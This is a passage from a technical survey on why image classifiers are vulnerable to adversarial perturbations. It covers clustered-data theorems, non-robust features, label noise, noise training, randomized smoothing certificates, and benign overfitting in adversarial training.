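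Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point is similarly fragile when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and not too numerous. The theorem covers only attacks on training inputs. Their experiments did not test vulnerability with clean labels, because they used random labels, which left the networks nothing to predict on new inputs.

### Clusters of clean data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs with correct labels. The data form $k$ equally common clusters whose centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. All inputs in a cluster have the same label and scatter around its centre with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each coordinate.

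If the training set has at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, but not vastly more, every stationary point of the margin problem classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But if each label covers at least a fixed share of the clusters, some step of length at most order $\sqrt{d/k}$ along the signed sum $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ changes almost every prediction when each input is moved against its own label. Another network of the same kind is just as accurate but withstands any perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/8$. These results hold for any number of hidden neurons.

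A network that averages the cluster centres shows how the attack works. Let $J_+$ and $J_-$ be the positive and negative clusters, with $k/2$ in each, and let the centres be exactly orthogonal. The network computes

$$f(x)=\max\!\left(0,\frac1d\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\right)-\max\!\left(0,\frac1d\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\right).$$

At the centre of a positive cluster, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The attacker subtracts $\eta\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ from the input. This lowers the first term by $\eta k/2$ and raises the second by the same amount, so the output becomes $1-\eta k$. It reaches zero at $\eta=1/k$, where the perturbation has length

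$$\frac1k\sqrt{kd}=\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, each centre has length 100 and any two are 141 apart, but a perturbation just longer than 10 changes the label. It moves the input along the directions of all 100 centres, by only 1% of a centre's length in each. Frei and colleagues' robust network has one neuron per cluster, whose negative bias keeps it inactive on other clusters. Small movements towards other centres therefore have no effect, and no perturbation of a cluster centre shorter than 50 can change the network's answer.

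If the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule interpolates the training data and classifies new inputs correctly, but changing its answer takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$, which is a length of about 71 in this example. The rule performs badly with wrong labels, but on clean clusters it is more robust than the trained network. Interpolation alone therefore cannot explain the network's adversarial vulnerability.

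Frei and colleagues' conditions are strict. For exactly orthogonal centres and tight clusters with $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, they allow at most nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With $\sigma=1$, they exclude even two clusters in a million dimensions. The theorem establishes a mechanism in very high dimensions, but experiments are needed to determine whether it operates in image networks.

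### Feature averaging

The theorem of Frei and colleagues describes the network in the limit of infinite training and does not show that it averages the centres. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that it does average them when training starts from very small weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, in a network whose output weights stay fixed. The weights of each positive neuron come close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and those of each negative neuron come close to a multiple of the sum of the negative centres.

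A network can fit the class labels without distinguishing clusters of the same class. When Li and colleagues labelled each training input with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent aligned each neuron with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-class predictor withstood perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible. They also constructed a fragile network that fits the cluster labels, so finer labels do not guarantee robustness unless the training algorithm finds a robust solution.

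Their proof requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, but the pattern also appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. They then trained ResNet18 networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, each made by merging the ten original classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on the ten original labels were more robust to PGD attacks on the two-class task than networks trained on the merged labels. Neither set of labels contained added noise, so the difference came from how much detail the labels gave. But ten labels are far from enough to make a network robust, since ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 networks still fail almost completely under attack.

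Another way to discourage averaging is to change the activation function. Min and Vidal raise a neuron's response to a power, so that one large response counts for more than many small ones. On artificial data with ten clusters, ordinary ReLU training came close to the averaging network, while training with the third power came close to a different classifier that keeps the clusters separate. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal prove that such activations lead to robust solutions on clustered data in the limit of infinitely small training steps.

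Even when training converges to a robust classifier, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse a network with two neurons and two training inputs, at $-1$ and $1$, with opposite labels. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it. But for almost every starting point, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The labels here are clean and the training bias favours robustness, so a network can also be less robust than necessary simply because training stopped before it converged.

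### Networks with random weights

A network can be sensitive to small perturbations before any training. In the simplest case, the output is $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is an input with $d$ values and $w$ is a random weight vector of length 1. The output typically has size $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of about that length along $w$ is enough to reverse its sign. For $d = 3{,}072$, this is 1.8% of the input's length.

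Several papers prove similar results for deeper networks. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, recounts how they became more general:

- Daniely and Shacham proved that random ReLU networks have adversarial examples if the depth is constant and each layer is narrower than the one before. Gradient descent with small steps finds them.
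- Bubeck and colleagues treated two-layer networks of general width.
- A paper by Bartlett and other co-authors, separate from the work on benign overfitting, extended the result to deeper networks whose layer widths do not differ exponentially. A single gradient step finds the perturbation.
- Montanari and Wu removed the remaining condition on width.

Daniely extends these results to convolutional networks with a proof based on rotations. Rotating the input of a random network does not change the distribution of its outputs. If the activation functions are odd, so that $\phi(-t)=-\phi(t)$, positive and negative outputs are equally common over all rotations of an input. An isoperimetric inequality then implies that almost every rotated input is close to another whose output has the opposite sign.

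For a fully connected network with odd activations and an even number of inputs $d$, the theorem guarantees a perturbation of relative length $9.8/\sqrt{d-2}$ with at least 90% probability. That is 18% of the input's length for $d=3{,}072$ and 2.5% for $d=150{,}528$. In the convolutional case, $d$ is the number of channels at each position, which is only three for a colour image. The ReLU theorem requires many channels, so it does not cover a standard network that takes colour images directly as input.

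These results show that a network can be sensitive in high dimensions without training or wrong labels. They are weaker evidence about trained networks, as Vardi and colleagues point out, because training can remove properties that random weights have. A random network's answers are also arbitrary before any perturbation, whereas adversarial examples are puzzling in networks that are usually right.

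### Predictive but fragile features

The averaging network is fragile although the data permit a robust one. In other cases the data themselves reward fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function $g$ of the input. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb E[y\,g(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if

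$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le r}y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is also positive. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

Suppose the label $y$ is $\pm 1$ and each of 1,000 input coordinates equals $0.1y$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A single coordinate predicts the label with 54% accuracy, and the sign of their sum is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.2 towards the wrong class reverses the sign of each coordinate's mean, and the sum's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The labels are always correct and the sum is the best predictor, so neither cleaning the labels nor avoiding an exact fit would help.

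Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 to test whether real networks use such features. They chose a target class for each training image, made a small adversarial change that led an ordinary network to predict that class, and relabelled the image as that class. Almost every new label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

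With randomly chosen targets, test accuracy was about 63%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of a class received the next class as its target, so the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong class. Test accuracy was still about 44%. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary images.

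This is strong evidence that networks use predictive patterns people do not notice, but it does not show that every adversarial perturbation contains such a pattern. The experiment also leaves open whether an equally accurate robust classifier exists. One exists for the clusters of Frei and colleagues, and better training can find it. With the 1,000 weak coordinates, a classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust.

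### Class regions with thousands of dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, including images that look like noise. They change random noise images by gradient steps until the network gives that class a probability above 90%. From many such images, they estimate the number of dimensions in which the set varies, using the participation ratio $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ of the covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.

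For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the sets had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class had about 10. For an ImageNet network, the sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural images had roughly 20. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results even when the text was a string of meaningless letters.

The researchers argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the image space, so every image lies close to every class. They illustrate this with randomly placed ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions. As an ellipsoid's dimension increases to its maximum, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than natural images do.

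The correlation fits the explanation but does not establish causation. The ellipsoids are still about 7 away from a typical image, whereas an attack that changes every CIFAR value by 8/255 has length 1.74. The sampling method also starts from noise that varies in every dimension. If a small change is enough to make the network confident, the final images keep almost all of that variation, and the measured dimension is partly a result of the vulnerability rather than an independent cause of it.

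### Tolerance of random input noise

Most of these accounts predict that a network will tolerate random noise much larger than a successful attack. In the regression example, an attack of length 0.4 raises the risk by 0.27, while a random perturbation of the same length raises it by only about 0.00001. For three other examples, the table gives the approximate length of the attack and of random noise that typically changes the output by the same amount.

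| Example | Length of attack | Length of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging network, $d=10{,}000$, $k=100$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Random linear predictor, $d=3{,}072$ | 1.8% of input length | Input length |
| Sum of 1,000 weak coordinates | 3.2 | 100 |

The ratio is $\sqrt d$ in every row because each output is nearly linear in the relevant range. Li and colleagues' theorem covers both effects for a trained network. Their inputs typically lie a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from their cluster centres, and the network classifies almost all of them correctly, but attacks of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ succeed on almost all of them.

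The dimension of a class region does not predict how often random noise will change the predicted class. A half-space has the full dimension of the input space, and noise may cross its boundary often or almost never, depending on how far the input is from the boundary. A small ball around a mislabelled training input also has full dimension, but noise in high dimensions would almost never land in it.

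This difference between half-spaces and small balls helps explain why Ford and colleagues could estimate attack distances from errors under large noise. Such estimates would work if the boundaries were broad and nearly flat, as in the averaging and weak-coordinate examples, but not if the errors were isolated around wrong labels. Fitted wrong labels can also create broad error regions, though, so the measurements cannot rule out a contribution from them.

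### The part that label noise explains

Label noise can account for most of the adversarial vulnerability in some models. In the earlier example with one strong and 100,000 weak directions, fitting noisy labels produced an adversarial risk of 1.2. With clean labels, the same method's risk would be about 0.012, close to the true function's 0.01. Fitting noise also does lasting damage in low-dimensional regression and makes image networks trained on randomized labels more vulnerable.

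Label noise does not explain why image networks are so vulnerable before anyone adds noise. Standard datasets contain some wrong labels, but the networks in the cluster theorems are fragile without any, and the relabelling experiment shows that networks use fragile patterns that predict correct labels. The experiments do not yet show how much of an ordinary image network's vulnerability comes from training bias, from fragile features or from the few wrong labels in its data. Correcting the labels would remove only the last of these causes.

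## Whether training for one kind of robustness gives the other

If tolerance of random noise and resistance to attack depend on the same properties of a network, training that improves one should improve the other. Ford and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, but their adversarially trained MNIST network became less accurate on noisy images.

### Training on noisy images

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One had ordinary training, one trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, and one had adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy on clean images and on several corruptions from a standard benchmark, each averaged over five severity levels. Shot noise imitates the graininess of photographs taken in dim light, and impulse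 noise corrupts isolated pixels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with random noise by about 15 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by nine. Training on noise raised accuracy on noisy images more and lowered clean accuracy less. Both methods made the network worse at recognizing images with fog or changed contrast, so neither made it robust to image changes in general.

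Yin and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting images into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies. When they added single waves of $\ell_2$ length 4 to the images, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks were much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones, which fog and contrast changes mainly affect.

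However, training on noise that matches the frequencies of a corruption is not enough to protect against it. Another network, trained on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, had 46.3% accuracy on the densest fog, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network.

A defence cannot stop attacks by filtering out high frequencies, because an attacker can still change the broad shading of an image. PGD perturbations against the ordinary network covered all frequencies, and those against the adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies.

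### Noise training with abundant, correctly labelled data

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tests noise training on a task with practically unlimited data. A formula turns 1,200 random numbers into a curve, and a network has to decide from a 60 by 60 pixel image whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the correct labels, and the network trains on 66 million images without repeats, so wrong labels and scarce data cannot explain most of the remaining errors.

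They also compared two attacks on the network, one that changes the pixels directly and one that changes the numbers that generate the curve. The second attack keeps the image on the data manifold, the set of images the formula can produce. Since it may change whether the curve crosses itself, they recomputed the correct label each time.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
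| Ordinary | On the data manifold, most harmful size | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | On pixels, $\ell_2$ length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.08$ | On pixels, $\ell_2$ length 0.15 | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the data manifold removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors, and training on noisy images had a similar effect. The comparison between the restricted attack and the pixel attack is not exact, because their sizes are measured in different units: pixels for the pixel attack, and the numbers that generate the curve for the restricted one. But the researchers tried nine sizes of the restricted attack, and even the most harmful was far weaker than the pixel attack.

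The flat-boundary formula helps explain why noise training worked so well. The training noise has a typical length of 4.8, which is 32 times the attack's length of 0.15. A flat boundary 0.15 from an image would put about 3% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Training penalizes these errors, which pushes the boundary away from the image. PGD was still much more effective than random noise of the same length.

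The benefit shrank at higher resolution. On images of 120 by 120 pixels, an attack with the same change per pixel has length 0.30, and the noise-trained network was 88.52% accurate under this attack. Kindermans and Staats note that in experiments by Ford and colleagues, noise training protected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks much less. Those datasets are far smaller, and some ImageNet photographs have several reasonable labels.

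Adding noise during adversarial training can also improve robustness to attacks not used in training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with and without a regularizer based on Gaussian noise. At one setting of the regularizer, clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.7% and accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack rose from 84.0% to 84.4%. Under $\ell_\infty$ attack, which was not used in training, accuracy rose from about 8% to 17%.

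*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injected noise into a network's hidden layers, shaped to match how those layers respond to altered images. Noise modelled on the response to Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well as noise modelled on the response to attacks. Robustness to other image changes mostly did not transfer. These results may overstate the protection, because randomness inside a network can make the gradients that some attacks use unreliable.

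### How a majority vote gives a certified radius

Randomized smoothing turns tolerance of noise into a guarantee against attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a new classifier $g$ that returns the most common answer of $f$ on noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

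Suppose there are two classes and $f$ assigns class A to a share $p>1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ moves every noisy copy by $\delta$. The majority vote is still A if $f$ assigns A to more than half of the moved copies.

To obtain a guarantee for every possible $f$, we look for the one whose vote for A falls the most. It should answer B at the points that become relatively more common after the move. At a point $z$, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

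$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and answers B on the far side. Since it must answer A on a share $p$ of the original cloud, the boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, which reduces the share of A to

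$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A 99% vote thus gives a certified radius of $2.33\sigma$, or 0.58 for $\sigma=0.25$. In the worst case, an attack of length $\sigma$ lowers the vote from 99% to 91%, one of length $2\sigma$ lowers it to 63%, and one of length $2.33\sigma$ produces a tie. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Ford and colleagues had to assume a nearly flat boundary to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The certified radius holds for a boundary of any shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

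### Why the certificate does not cover the original classifier

The guarantee applies to $g$, but $f$ may still make an error very close to $x$. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier $f$ is wrong only within 0.1 of a mislabelled training image, and a test image lies 0.15 from that training image. An attack slightly longer than 0.05 makes $f$ wrong. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical length of about 14 and almost never lands in the small error region, so the vote is practically unanimous and $g$ still classifies the test image correctly.

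$f$ returns the wrong label at the mislabelled training image, but $g$ returns the correct one. Smoothing can therefore remove the vulnerability caused by fitting a wrong label, because $g$ no longer fits that label. It helps less if fitting the label has changed $f$ over a wide region, because many of the noisy copies then fall in that region.

In practice, the vote share has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If the classifier assigns 99,000 of the copies to the same class, accounting for sampling error lowers the certified radius from $2.33\sigma$ to about $2.29\sigma$. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$.

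The original classifier must also recognize images in heavy noise, so the researchers trained it on noisy images. The table gives their best ImageNet results at four radii. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that $g$ classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated $\ell_2$ radius.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy of $g$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
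| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network of the same architecture reached 76% clean accuracy, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by at least nine points. The certified radii are also small compared with the noise. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a length of about 97. An attack of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by only a third of a brightness step.

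### The method in 2026

Computation is still a major obstacle for randomized smoothing. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations. The paper also argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for some security uses. It therefore develops networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which give certain guarantees, and scales them to billions of parameters. Some researchers who use randomized smoothing now clean up the noisy copies before classification with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

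*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for randomized smoothing by approximating the network as locally linear and calculating how noise passes through it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method certified more images than standard smoothing and was almost ten times faster.

The same paper shows that smoothing depends heavily on training with noise. Voting over noisy copies of an image does not make a network robust if the network cannot recognize those copies. For attacks measured by the sum of the absolute changes, three earlier smoothing methods certified only 10% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 when the underlying network had ordinary training, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With noise-trained networks, the same methods certified 56% to 70%.

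Researchers have also adapted smoothing to other threats. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotated images, poisoned training data and systems of several learning agents. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to detecting attacks on computer networks. The share of inputs that withstood its test attacks exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the first figure leaves out inputs that the detector misclassified even without an attack. The researchers also designed the attacks against a different model, which usually makes them weaker.

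### Overfitting during adversarial training

Adversarial training can overfit even without added label noise. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) describes experiments that Rice and co-authors published in 2020. On several real datasets, the loss on attacked test inputs began to rise after the first reduction in the training step size, while the loss on attacked training inputs kept falling. In this pattern, called robust overfitting, the robustness gained on training inputs does not carry over to new ones. One common remedy, as in the theory of very wide networks, is to stop training early.

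Two theorems describe adversarially trained models that fit wrong labels with little harm. Both assume two classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, independent noise of roughly unit size in each of $d$ coordinates, and a small fraction $\eta$ of wrong labels.

Chen and colleagues study linear classifiers with a fixed number of training examples and a bounded $\ell_2$ perturbation radius. If $\|\mu\|_2$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$ but no faster than $\sqrt d$, the adversarial risk approaches $\eta$ as $d$ grows. This is the lowest possible value, because the risk is measured against the noisy labels.

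Simulations with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels tested the condition. With $\|\mu\|_2=d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, the adversarial risk fell steadily to 10% as the dimension grew. With $\|\mu\|_2=d^{0.2}$, it fell at first and then rose. The classifiers fitted every training label in all three cases.

Wang and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues did not prove that their classifier also fits the attacked training inputs. Their own theorem does so for networks with one hidden layer. For a perturbation radius $r$ that is not too large, it also bounds the adversarial risk by

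$$\eta+2\exp\!\left(-c\,\|\mu\|_2^2\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\frac{r}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)^{2}\right)$$

for positive constants $c$ and $C$. The bound is close to $\eta$ when the classes are far apart and the attack is short compared with $\|\mu\|_2$. Once $r$ reaches $\|\mu\|_2$, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 50%.

### Why these theorems do not contradict the negative ones

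A classifier can fit wrong labels and still resist attacks. For example, suppose there are 100 training examples in 100,000 dimensions, ten of them with wrong labels, and $\|\mu\|_2=20$. Let the weight vector be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, $-1$ or $+1$. Training in the setting of Chen and colleagues begins with a step in the direction of this vector.

The 90 correct and 10 wrong labels together contribute $80\mu$, which has length 1,600. The noise in the inputs adds a component of length about 3,160, so the whole vector has length about 3,540. New inputs lie on the correct side of the boundary at an average distance of $80\times400/3{,}540\approx9.0$, with a standard deviation of about 1. An attack of length 5 succeeds on about three new inputs in 100,000.

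The classifier also fits the wrong labels. The weight vector includes each training input's own noise, which pulls that input about 28 units towards its given label. For a mislabelled input, the class centre pulls about 9 units back towards the true class, so the input ends up about 19 units inside the wrong class. An attack of length 5 cannot change that input's predicted label either.

If we halve both $\|\mu\|_2$ and the attack length, the classifier still fits every label, but new inputs are only about 2.5 from the boundary on average. Its error is 0.7% without an attack and about 52% under an attack of length 2.5. A classifier with weights along $\mu$ would keep new inputs about 10 from the boundary and almost never fail. So the same method can be robust or fragile, depending on how far apart the classes are.

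The negative theorems rely on conditions that are absent here:

- **Covering arguments** require a mislabelled training input within the attacker's reach. In the example, two inputs are typically almost 450 apart, so an attack of length 5 never gets from one to another. The extra risk that Peng and Yang derive likewise requires a training input within reach.
- **Regression** counts every change in the output, whereas moving an input from 9 units to 4 units on the correct side leaves its class unchanged. The theorem of Hao and Zhang concerns regression, and ordinary rather than adversarial training.

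The positive theorems also do not describe typical image datasets, because they require the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so it would need about 2.5 billion dimensions, but it has only 3,072. Wang and colleagues also see no conflict between their work and robust overfitting, because they assume a particular data distribution and limit the attack's size.

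*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each one. Adversarial training resembles ordinary training when the perturbations are small. When they are moderate, the network stops learning which patches matter and behaves like a linear model, though it can still be robust. The data in the proof contain noisy patches but no wrong labels, so the theorem does not show that a transformer can fit wrong labels safely.

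### Discouraging memorization

If memorizing individual training examples makes networks vulnerable to attack, discouraging it should improve accuracy under attack more than accuracy on unperturbed images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested a regularizer meant to reduce memorization. They gave each training image an additional random label and trained a small extra layer to predict it from the network's final features. The layer can predict these labels only if the features identify individual images, so the regularizer penalizes the rest of the network when the layer predicts them well.

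On ImageNet, the extra layer recovered about 70% of the random labels without the penalty and close to none with a strong penalty. The table compares accuracy without the penalty and at its best setting. The Gaussian noise had $\sigma=0.1$, and the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. FGSM is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and APGD-T is a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

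| Test | Without regularizer | With regularizer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 67.0% | 68.5% | 1.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.1% | 26.2% | 1.1 |
| FGSM | 23.4% | 24.9% | 1.5 |
| PGD | 16.6% | 18.0% | 1.4 |
| APGD-T | 17.6% | 18.5% | 0.9 |

The regularizer slightly improved accuracy in all conditions, but accuracy under attack rose by no more than clean accuracy did, so the network remained almost as fragile as before. Uncertainties of 0.2 to 0.8 points make the small differences between the gains hard to interpret.

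This only partly tests whether memorization causes vulnerability, because penalizing memorization in the final features increased it in several earlier layers. The network may have moved the information instead of discarding it. The effect on clean accuracy depends on the data, since the same regularizer lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class.

A different regularizer assigns each class its own block of features and penalizes activity outside that block. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* that this penalty improved tolerance of label noise, corrupted images and attacks. However, their proof of robustness covers limited changes in the features, not in the image. A tiny change to the image can cause a large change in the features, so the proof does not give a certified radius for the input.

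Becker and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. With their regularizer, the networks fitted fewer of the wrong labels, while accuracy on the correctly labelled training images stayed high. The attack results in the table come from networks trained on the original labels. Attacking the networks trained on partly wrong labels, both with and without the regularizer, would test more directly whether leaving wrong labels unfitted makes a network robust.
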